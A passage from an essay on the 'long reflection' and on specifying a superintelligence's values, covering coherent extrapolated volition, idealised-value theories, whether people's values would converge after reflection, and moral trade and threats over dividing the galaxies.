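Muehlhaeuser considers combining enforcement with open debate one of the central challenges. Groups might leave early if they expected too much control, or try to disarm others they considered dangerous if they expected too little. People also need a deep understanding of science to decide what to do with the galaxies, but some of what they learned might enable a small group to destroy everyone. He thinks a long reflection is unlikely to happen, though not so unlikely that people should ignore it. States now cooperate on a scale that would have been hard to imagine a thousand years ago, and in a very rich world every group would have a lot to gain from a deal.

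One solution would be to police equipment rather than opinions. A movement that wanted to settle space immediately could publish, recruit and stand for election, and inspectors would step in only if it began to build a launcher. This could work if launchers were large and easy to see. But probes can build more probes wherever they land, so a single successful launch might be enough to settle space. If people could build such a probe in a private workshop, inspectors would have to watch everybody. People who know they are being watched may keep unpopular opinions to themselves even when the law allows them to speak.

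The inspectors themselves would be a risk. An agency strong enough to stop every launch on Earth might also be strong enough to impose its own values, and it could be very hard to remove.

### A much shorter delay

The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) defends the basic idea but proposes a less extreme version. It accepts that people could not freeze progress for a thousand years to reflect. But once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of reflection with its help might achieve more than humans could in a thousand years without it. The essay also argues from history, as MacAskill did in 2018. People who had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

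The central claim is that people should think carefully before making decisions that will affect the cosmos for billions of years. The author describes this claim as modest, even a bit trivial. It does not depend on moral realism. Someone who believes beauty is subjective can still see that making the universe as beautiful as possible would take careful thought.

The essay also answers people who doubt that more reflection would help. The author says they should want people to reflect less than they do now, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This is not very convincing, since a doubter might think that a month of thought greatly improves a decision and that a further century adds nothing. She could also think that experience has taught people roughly how much thought ordinary decisions need. The author's argument is stronger for decisions about galaxies, since nobody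 has any experience of those.

One reader objected that today's AI systems are not good at genuinely creative thinking, so the reflection would have to proceed at human speed, and humanity could die out before it finished. These systems are improving quickly, so they may soon be good at it. The reader also pointed out that mistakes accumulate in long reasoning without evidence. If each step in an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the conclusion, an argument with twenty steps has only a 36 per cent chance of being right. Thinking faster does not improve those odds, although independent checks and small experiments might. The reader concluded, as Larks did, that people should reflect while they expand into space. That would give them more experience to learn from, but some of the expansion would be irreversible.

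A delay of a few years avoids several of the objections to a delay of thousands. Small changes have little time to add up, the economy can keep growing, and hardly anyone has to make sacrifices for a result they will never see. A short delay is also more realistic to enforce. If the chance that someone launches early is one per cent each year, a five-year wait has a 95 per cent chance of lasting, while a thousand-year wait has almost none. But AI that speeds up philosophy would probably also speed up the building of probes and weapons, so the yearly chance of an early launch might be higher.

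Stocker's objection about the order of events still applies, and it is more serious for the short version than for Ord's. The planning in *For A Deep Reflection* relies on help from superintelligence, while Ord wants people to postpone superintelligence because building it could be an irreversible mistake. Stocker considered this kind of shortcut in 2020. On the figures he cites, a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done in about a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build the machine, and they might ruin the future in the process. Anyone who wants a quick reflection therefore has to decide beforehand whether to trust such a machine. Anyone unwilling to take that risk needs to keep a much slower process going, perhaps for thousands of years, without anyone else building the machine before it finishes.

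## Handing the reflection to a machine

A machine that could predict what people would conclude after reflection could act on those conclusions without waiting for people to reach them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as the goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay he wrote for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

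Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. One fact is enough to correct him. But Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. To say what a superintelligence should do, he would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Some of his present wishes are still relevant, since he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip is.

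### What the machine would predict

The machine would study people's minds and work out what they would want, in Yudkowsky's words, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". By thinking faster, he also means thinking better. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way if he thought for another week.

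If we were more the people we wish we were, we might no longer have some of our desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is that he hates Steve. But Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him, so the machine does not count the murder among the things Fred wants.

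The machine would also predict how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky expects many of these predictions to be poor. A person's future wishes may be close to random, which he calls spread. They may contradict one another, which he calls muddle, as when someone would want a banana only if she did not have one. A person may also be very distant from her extrapolated wishes. She would accept some as soon as someone explained them, accept others only after a long education, and be unable to understand some at all.

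### Acting where wishes agree

Extrapolated wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little muddle or spread, and nobody strongly opposes them. Unlike under majority rule, a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky expected knowledge to remove some conflicts, though whether people would agree after reflection is a separate question.

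Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the machine should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer or shut itself down. It should not force people's wishes into agreement, because humanity may not want anything in particular.

Yudkowsky also thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Within two days, he had partly changed his mind. He worried that such rules would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better,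 so he no longer thought they clearly belonged in the starting procedure.

A machine that followed this procedure might still choose to delay. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to give civilisation emergency help and time to grow up, and not to decide their future for them. As people became wiser, their actual votes could gradually replace the machine's predictions. People might therefore get something like a long reflection, but with a superintelligence already in charge of their safety.

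### Why specify a procedure

Yudkowsky's main aim was to avoid locking in the values of whoever happened to build the machine. Like MacAskill, he thought people today were probably making moral mistakes without noticing, and programmers who wrote down a few moral principles would preserve their own mistakes. They would also leave things out. If people care about 245 different things and the programmers list ten, the machine may sacrifice the other 235, for example by taking away everyone's freedom to keep them safe.

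Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to do it well. Neither side would agree to program in the other's values. But each could advise the other to consider what it would want if it knew more, and to include the rest of humanity in case it was wrong. He concludes that he should follow that advice himself.

He also wanted the procedure to be able to replace itself. If people's extrapolated wishes were that no machine should act on them, the machine would build something else or shut down.

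Bostrom argued for a similar approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, and anyone who programmed their favourite theory into an AI would probably be wrong too. A superintelligence would be better at working out what is valuable, so people should tell it what to look for and let it find the answer. The EA Forum's article *Indirect normativity* defines the term as any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

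Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do what is morally right. A moral realist may find this attractive, but if there are no moral truths, the instruction has no clear meaning. If there are, they might require something terrible for us. For example, if hedonists are right, the machine might have to turn everyone into hedonium. Yudkowsky's proposal does not depend on whether there are moral truths. If some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, the people in the machine's predictions would come to accept it. If there is no such argument, the machine can still act on their wishes.

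By December 2014, Bostrom was looking for less ideal goals that might be easier to give an AI (*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*). He still considered coherent extrapolated volition a candidate for the best solution, but thought it might be very difficult to implement.

### One person's judgement, defined in advance

Yudkowsky never said exactly how to extrapolate a wish. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal precisely, using one person instead of all humanity. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a later essay, describes the proposal in two steps. The programmers specify a mathematical model of someone's brain, then an imaginary environment in which that person could reflect for centuries with great resources. The AI's goal is to promote whatever values she would have settled on by the end.

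The goal can be well defined even if nobody runs this process. Similarly, 7¹⁰⁰⁰ has a definite value even if nobody writes it out, and we can tell that it is odd without calculating it. An AI that can't simulate centuries of thought might still be confident about some of the conclusions. For example, whatever the person decided about population ethics, she would almost certainly not want the AI to kill everyone while she thought about it.

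Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. A precise definition makes it easier to see what could go wrong. A person who spent centuries in an artificial world might go mad, or invent a cult and join it. Most of us would then say the process had failed, so "her values" cannot simply mean whatever the process produces.

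Under both proposals, predicting someone's reflection may also require a model of her so detailed that it is conscious. The machine might then create and destroy huge numbers of people just to find out what they want. Yudkowsky considered limiting the machine to models that are not conscious, but admitted that this could bias the results, including about which models are conscious.

### The commitment that remains

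If the machine can make its predictions quickly, it avoids most of the harm of delay. Suppose that a thousand years of human reflection would certainly find the best use of the galaxies, provided civilisation survived, and that any other outcome is worthless. With a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. A machine with a 40 per cent chance of getting the answer right would therefore be the better choice. If people could reduce the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, the machine would need a better than 90 per cent chance of being right.

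However, the choice of procedure now becomes irreversible. Yudkowsky recognised this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The machine may be able to rewrite its procedure, but the original procedure determines which rewrites count as improvements. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standards.

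One such choice is whether to combine everybody's wishes or act on each person's separately. Extrapolating each person's wishes separately seems to respect individuals more, but a machine that consulted only a six-month-old baby might turn it into something other than an adult human, because nothing in the baby's mind includes a wish to become one. Yudkowsky also argued that people could later use a collective procedure to switch to an individual one, but could never use an individual procedure to change the rules that everyone shared. He therefore preferred to start with the collective procedure, which people could undo.

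This is a good reason to start collectively, but it does not make doing so safe. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, who would have no way to reverse the decision. He still refused to write a list of protected rights into the procedure, because he said that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

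He considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before anyone let the machine act. But even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have questioned abolishing slavery if it led to them. A judge with present-day values might likewise reject real moral progress. Without a judge, though, nobody would catch a procedure that had gone wrong.

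If the judge says no, the programmers can try another procedure, but a programmer who keeps trying until she likes the result is using her own values. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four bits.

### The same arguments in two orders

Even one person's idealised values may depend on how she reaches them. Suppose Anna has to decide whether to fill a galaxy with copies of the happiest possible mind or with many different minds that are slightly less happy. She will read four arguments, each of which would convince her if it were the only one she read.

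| For the copies | For variety |
|---|---|
| Nothing makes a world better unless someone feels the difference | A library of a million good books is better than a million copies of the best one |
| No copy would know it was a copy, so none would miss anything | It would be sad if a species died out, even if an equally happy one replaced it |

Anna changes her mind as little as possible. She accepts a new argument unless she would have to give up at least as many arguments as she would gain.

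Suppose she reads the arguments for the copies first and accepts both. When she reaches the library example, she replies that libraries exist for readers who want different books, while minds do not exist for anyone else's benefit. She attributes the sadness about the species to the feelings of spectators. She concludes that the galaxy should contain copies.

If she reads the arguments for variety first, she accepts those instead. She then rejects the claim that someone must feel the difference, because she has concluded from the library that a collection can be better even if no item in it is better. She also thinks the copies can lose something without missing it, just as a man whose friends secretly despise him has lost something even if he never finds out.

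Both conclusions are stable. If Anna goes back to one of the arguments she rejected, accepting it would mean giving up two arguments for one. Accepting both would mean giving up two for two, so she still doesn't change her mind. In each case she has read all four arguments, followed the same rule and made no mistake of fact or logic. She can also explain where the other Anna went wrong. The four arguments can be read in 24 orders. Under her rule the first argument always settles the outcome, so 12 orders lead to copies and 12 to variety.

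If someone asks a machine what Anna would want after reading everything, there is no single answer. She could read all four arguments before accepting any, but then she would have two on each side and need another way to decide. The machine could simulate her reading in both orders and divide the galaxy equally, but neither version of her had chosen that rule.

A realist may object that Anna is reasoning badly. If she treated "variety matters" as a hypothesis and updated its probability by conditionalisation, the order in which she read the arguments would not affect her conclusion. To do this, she would need to know beforehand how convincing each argument was likely to seem if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. On many antirealist views, there is no independent fact for the hypothesis to be about. What Anna reads may change what she cares about as well as what she believes.

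### Choosing the procedure already takes values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general version of this argument in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. This view can look like a way to correct ordinary mistakes. For example, Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, and he would change his mind if he knew that the puppy was a robot that feels nothing. But people also have conflicting desires and intuitions, and learning more facts will not always help them decide which to keep.

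Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, whose brain might have to be as large as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe, as he calls this version, shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. That world is probably not conscious, and Galaxy Joe cannot explain to him what is good about it. Galaxy Joe says it would be a terrible mistake to choose the alternative, a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, but he could not tell from that agreement whether the process would give him insight or turn him into something alien.

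The same doubt can arise about a book. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns nearly every reader into an egoist. An altruist knows that if she read it, she would be glad she had. She has to decide whether her idealised self should read it, and she can't settle this by asking what she would think afterwards.

Perhaps she could choose a procedure on neutral grounds, such as giving herself all the information there is. But as Anna's case shows, people with all the information can still disagree about how to weigh it. She could instead choose the procedure she trusts now, but she may be torn between several, and if her present choice is final, it can never turn out to be a mistake. Or she could ask which procedure her idealised self would choose, but she would first need a procedure for idealising herself. It is also not enough that she would approve of a procedure after going through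 it, because someone could be brainwashed into approving of brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that choosing a procedure is partly deciding who to be. He still thinks idealisation has some use. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but probably none of them would want to spend all his resources on eating bricks. A machine could therefore confidently rule out some uses of the galaxies, even if it could not identify the best one. This supports Yudkowsky's original idea that the machine should need less agreement to stop something than to do it.

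Someone might still argue that everyone should defer to idealisation. If all reasonable procedures agree, a person who ignores them misses something important, and if they disagree, she apparently loses nothing by following one. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this is true only for people whose values are unsettled. Someone who is already sure that she cares about preventing suffering could lose what matters most to her if she followed an arbitrary procedure that led her to care about something else.

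Philosophers debated similar problems before anyone raised them about AI. Peter Railton suggested that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This idealised version of her acts as an adviser. She has no use for a beginner's guide to chess, but she may want her actual self to read one.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one adviser could understand all the lives she would have to compare. Someone who has lived in a dozen cities cannot easily know what village life is like for a person who has never left, and if she forgot the cities, she would lose the knowledge she needs for the comparison. Sobel also worried that the adviser might think so little of her actual self that she would consider that self better off dead. Rosati questioned why anyone should take advice from a person so different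 from herself.

Despite these objections, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a partial answer to Sobel. A machine could extrapolate several versions of the same person, from different starting times and along different paths. These versions would then vote and trade in a kind of parliament, so no single version would need to have lived every life. But if half of Anna's versions prefer copies and half prefer variety, the result will depend on the parliament's rules, which someone must also choose.

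### Whether the process can miss the person's values

In 2026, one reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that even the process of reflection an antirealist likes best is only a rough guide to what she truly values, so it would be dangerous for a machine to pursue the result as hard as it could. A schoolgirl may think she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud, train for ten years, and discover in her first month of work that she hates it. She can still change careers, but people who had turned the universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, could not reverse their decision.

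Another reader replied that people do not have a complete set of true values to discover. This reader argued that people know roughly what they want in familiar situations, but construct new values in very unfamiliar ones, and can do this in more than one way. The first reader agreed that several outcomes might be legitimate. A good process might lead to more or less libertarian views, for example, but it should not lead someone to accept slavery or join a cult.

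The first reader then offered an analogy. Suppose someone gives you a number hundreds of digits long and asks you to find its prime factors, the prime numbers that multiply together to make it, by any method you like. You soon find 2 and 7, then run the best computer available for a hundred years and find nothing more. Someone then tells you another factor, and you can check that it divides the number. Your method was reasonable and you fully endorsed it, but it missed that factor. Finally, a hypnotist convinces you that the answer is 2 × 2. You now feel certain, but you are further from the truth. A good process must be able to tell helpful information from harmful influence.

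A third participant, a moral antirealist, argued that values are unlike prime factors. A number has the same prime factors whatever method anyone uses to look for them, so we can judge a method by whether it finds them. On this participant's view, the values a person reaches through a process she endorses are her true values, and there is no further answer to find. But the participant granted that people may not yet know which process they would endorse, and that choosing one can be a way of finding out who they are.

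The reply is convincing about cases like Anna's. Anyone can multiply 2 by 2 and see that the hypnotist was wrong, but no calculation shows whether copies or variety is the right answer for her. The analogy is more convincing about the hypnotist. Anna can object to hypnosis now because it would change her mind regardless of the arguments, and she can do so without believing in a hidden right answer. An antirealist can therefore reject some processes as bad by a person's own standards and still accept that several good ones lead to different conclusions.

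The first reader suggested that people should avoid pursuing any single set of values too hard and begin with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty. People might even limit how far the future could depart from the values of humanity in 2026. The reader also saw a problem with such a limit, because earlier civilisations that set one would probably have required wives to obey their husbands.

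## Whether people who reflect would come to agree

Yudkowsky's machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and Ord hopes that a long reflection would lead to a final answer about the best kind of future. Both proposals depend on how much people would agree if they learned more and thought for longer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people would probably not agree enough, but could still achieve a lot by trading with each other.

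*No Easy Eutopia* concludes that very few possible futures come close to the best one. That doesn't show that people will fail to reach one of them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

### What kind of agreement would be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement would lead people to a near-best future only if it were widespread, accurate and motivational. It is widespread if most people with power share it. It is accurate if the shared view is correct or, for an antirealist, if it is the view she would hold after idealised reflection. It is motivational if people want to act on it enough to change how they use their resources. If everybody concluded that digital minds could suffer but kept mistreating them because it was cheap, their agreement would fail because it was not motivational.

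The test assumes reasonably good conditions, in which humanity survives and no earlier decision has ruled out the best futures. If people would pass it, it might hardly matter who was in charge, because even a world dictator would probably work out what was good, come to want it and bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

Whether people would come to agree depends largely on what they are trying to do. Suppose Alice gives money to the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she simply cares about the poor, she would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers say that she wants the good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing that happens to be good. But if she wants to do whatever is best, she would switch. She then wants the good *de dicto*, whatever it proves to be, and has a reason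 to find out what it is.

*Convergence and Compromise* acknowledges that philosophers often call the *de dicto* motive fetishistic. A mother who looked after her children only because morality favoured it would seem cold. But her love for them would not help her decide what to do with a distant galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people hit such a narrow target without aiming at it.

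Although traders who wanted only to enrich themselves have made the whole world richer, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who wanted only good lives for themselves would make the future as good as it could be. Such people would have little reason to create happy lives that did nothing for them, and might create digital servants whose lives went poorly. The best experiences might also be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, in which case nobody would pursue them out of self-interest.

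### Reasons to expect agreement

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Humanity may therefore seem to share the same basic values and only need better information.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different goals can all want them. That agreement may end once people can design minds from scratch. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

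People may also agree now because they have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection moves people's views at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the amount of reflection, so ten thousand times as much reflection would leave them a hundred times as far apart. This assumes that nothing pulls their views in the same direction, which a realist may deny.

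Moral progress seems to be evidence of such a pull. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted democracy and women's rights. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that this shift towards liberal values happened because people were discovering moral truths by intuition. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that antirealism explains the same history better.

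This history is hard to use as evidence because we judge past values by the values it produced. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might hold much more authoritarian values and see the past as a steady advance towards them. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once machines do all the work. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a past trend towards agreement is not enough to defend moral realism, and that anyone who relies on such a trend needs an actual history of how morality developed.

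Values may not even be converging. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 paper by Jackson and Medvedev, found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality widened over forty years. *Convergence and Compromise* cites this finding cautiously. Not every change has been progress, either, even by the standards of people who celebrate moral progress. Factory farming, for example, did not exist in 1900. A total utilitarian might also regret that families became smaller, since over a billion people might now live in the United States if American women had gone on having at least four children each.

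Even if the progress is real, its cause may not help with the questions that remain. Slaves, workers and women protested and organised, but chickens can't, people who never come into existence can't complain about it, and companies could design digital minds never to object to how their owners treat them.

A commenter on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, suggested another way progress might continue. Most people follow the morals of polite society, but a few actively look for what is right and gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better views are also more persuasive on average. The commenter thought truth and persuasiveness were unlikely to conflict unless the truth was so complicated that a simpler idea was more persuasive, and even that idea might be a close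 approximation. But on a fussy view, which few futures come close to satisfying, acting on a close approximation could still lose most of the value.

Superintelligent advisers could help more than any previous source of moral argument, by correcting factual mistakes and showing people where their reasoning failed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to improve people's beliefs, but they don't think it would make people ask for the right help or take the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. A religious believer might similarly ask an AI to reason only from scripture. And someone who learned that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see a reason to favour their partner over a stranger would probably still buy their partner a birthday present.

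Time for explanation might not be enough either. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of study may not persuade her in an afternoon, just as it would have been hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

Abundance is another reason for hope. A person gains less and less from each extra house, but each extra life she saves may matter as much as the last. Once she is rich enough, even a weak wish to do good should lead her to spend most of any further money on others. The argument works only if extra spending on herself loses value to her faster than extra spending on others does. It might not, if she wants to own as many galaxies as possible or thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000. She might also give her money to a worthless cause.

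As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Billionaires look less selfish when their giving is compared with their spending instead. A note in *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, because they reinvest most of their income and could still give it away later.

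Patience might also favour altruists. People who care about future generations save more, so they may eventually own most of the world's wealth. But a patient fanatic would gain in the same way, and if people settle the largest questions soon, there may not be time for savings to matter.

### Whether realism or antirealism would bring agreement

These replies weaken the case for expecting agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a general argument against expecting it, with one version that assumes moral realism is true and another that assumes it is false.

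If realism is true, what is right doesn't depend on what people want, so it may be very far from anything they want now. With enough help they might still discover it. But on an externalist view of moral belief, a person can sincerely believe that she ought to do something and feel no inclination to do it, as many people seem to with giving to charity. On an internalist view, a moral belief always brings some motivation, so people who feared that the truth would require them to give up comforts might avoid learning it, as some people avoid lectures about charity. On either view, the truth might not change what most people do.

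MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that this lack of motivation was the most likely way for convergence to fail. He added that believers might protect themselves from unwelcome arguments by controlling what information reached them.

The claim that the truth would seem alien to people is weaker than the claim about motivation. A realist like Huemer, who thinks people find moral truths by intuition, has reason to expect the truth to be at least partly familiar. Ideas that once seemed absurd have also come to move people deeply. Many people whose ancestors owned slaves would now risk a great deal to free one. That change took generations, which supports a longer wait, but it shows that ideas can stop seeming alien.

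Derek Parfit, a moral realist, made one of the most ambitious cases for convergence. Deep moral disagreement is a standard argument against realism, because it is hard to see how there could be a moral truth when people disagree so much. As Baumann explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018), Parfit tried to answer this argument in *On What Matters* (2011) by showing that the best versions of three major families of moral theory support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if people generally accepted them.

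If Parfit was right, careful thinkers have been closer to agreement than they realised, and more work could bring others closer too. That is a serious reason for hope about what a long reflection might achieve. But this agreement would settle less about what to do with the galaxies. Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists could all agree that we should follow the principles that make things go best, without knowing whether a galaxy of identical happy minds is better than a varied one. To find those principles, they would need to know what makes an outcome good, and they would still need to care enough to act on the answer.

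MacAskill has some sympathy for the realist hope. He told 80,000 Hours that large numbers of people might converge if the arguments for one view were very strong, or if anyone who had a certain experience could not help believing that it was good. But he is very uncertain, and thinks all eight billion people could also end up with quite different views.

Now suppose that antirealism is true. On the simplest version, the good is whatever a person prefers, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, the good is whatever that person would prefer after idealised reflection. People who reflect then have no independent answer to find, and even one person may be able to reach several different conclusions, as Anna's case showed.

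Ethics also has many open parameters, which are questions that a theory must answer but that its basic principles don't settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so already agree far more than most people do. They must still agree on what pleasure is, which of countless possible experiences is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Parfit himself pointed out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have little in common. Non-utilitarians must decide what else matters, how to weigh one good against another and how quickly each loses value as there is more of it. Methods of reflection have open parameters too, such as how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

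Small chances of disagreement add up. Suppose there are fifty such questions and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. If their answers are independent, they will agree on all fifty only about once in 200 times. Agreement could be more likely if they share a habit of mind, such as a strong taste for simple theories, that leads them to the same answers on many of the questions. The argument also matters less if a wide range of futures would be close to the best, because then two people could differ on several questions and each be nearly satisfied with the same result.

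An antirealist could reply that people have similar nervous systems, so they might agree on the experiences that attract everyone most strongly. *Convergence and Compromise* answers that people often value experiences they find unpleasant, such as exhausting exercise or sad films, and don't all value the same ones. Some readers said they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. They may be right that the wish would fade, but if it lasted, people could get on well without agreeing about much else.

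The argument counts against the view that humans would come to agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, shared human tastes are too vague to lead everyone to it. People would need to be led there by something outside human nature, such as a very strong argument, and that might persuade an alien too. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or many kinds of mind do. In either case, keeping humans in charge would not be enough by itself to produce a near-best future.

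Someone who expected almost nobody to share her final values might seek power for herself. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if she began with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold, she would still gain only a tiny fraction of what she wanted. They think she could do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects if many kinds of mind would come to share the same values on reflection.

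### Dividing the galaxies

People who never agree can still make deals. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argued that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. Moral trade is an exchange in which people with different moral views each get more of what they think is good. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter. If Bob agrees to start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved.

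The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose most people hold the common-sense view that a free and happy Milky Way is nearly as good as the future can get, while a minority are total utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets almost everything it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a deal like this could work even if the minority were much smaller. They consider groups as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

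Groups could also trade if one wanted results sooner than another, or was more willing to risk that aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Sometimes they could share the same resources. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators could easily find such deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

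Trade helps much less when both sides want as many galaxies as possible. Suppose two groups of utilitarians each own half of them, but disagree about which experiences are best, and each considers the other's favourite a tenth as valuable as its own. Without a deal, each achieves 50 per cent of what it wants from its own half and 5 per cent from the other's. Both would gain from creating a mixed form of life only if each rated it above 55 per cent of its favourite. MacAskill suspects that such mixtures are rare, because he thinks the best experiences are far better than the next best. Groups that seem very similar, such as two sects that worship different gods, can therefore have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that seems completely different, such as environmentalists.

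On views that value resources in proportion to their quantity, how good the future is depends heavily on how much people with the right view own before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those who want as many resources as they can get. That share is larger, but still far too small to produce a near-best future by itself.

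Concentrated power would make trade less useful. Suppose a tenth of people have the right view. If a lottery chose one person to rule, there would be a 10 per cent chance that the ruler had the right view; otherwise, people with that view would control nothing. If everyone had an equal share of power, those people would be certain to control a tenth, and trade might turn that into much more than a tenth of the possible value. In practice, people who fight their way to supreme power may also have worse values than someone chosen at random. Majority rule is risky too, because a majority could ban whatever a minority valued most.

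The timing of the bargain may also matter. Before people reflect, they don't know what they will come to value, so they may accept fair terms that they would refuse afterwards. While they are still fairly poor, modest shares may satisfy many of them, but once they are very rich, they may want each extra galaxy as much as the last. This is a reason to agree early on how to share the galaxies, even if people wait much longer to decide what to do with them. But an early division could be very hard to undo, so it would need some of the same caution.

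### Threats

Trade gives people a reason to learn what others value, but they can also use that knowledge to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his galaxies. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat so that people believe her next time. If he gives in, he loses resources that he would have used well. Either way, he is probably worse off than if she had never existed.

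MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his biggest worry about a future of widely shared power and trade. Paying farmers to close factory farms, for instance, might encourage someone to open the worst farm imaginable to collect the money. She could claim that she had always planned to open it, and the people paying her might have no way to tell whether that was true.

Even a few threats could do great damage if bad things count for much more than good things. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and use the other 99 per cent as well as they can. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98 per cent of the maximum. If bads count ten times as much, it is worth 89 per cent. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, which is slightly worse than nothing. Views that set separate limits on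 how much goods and bads can count can be just as sensitive to a few threats.

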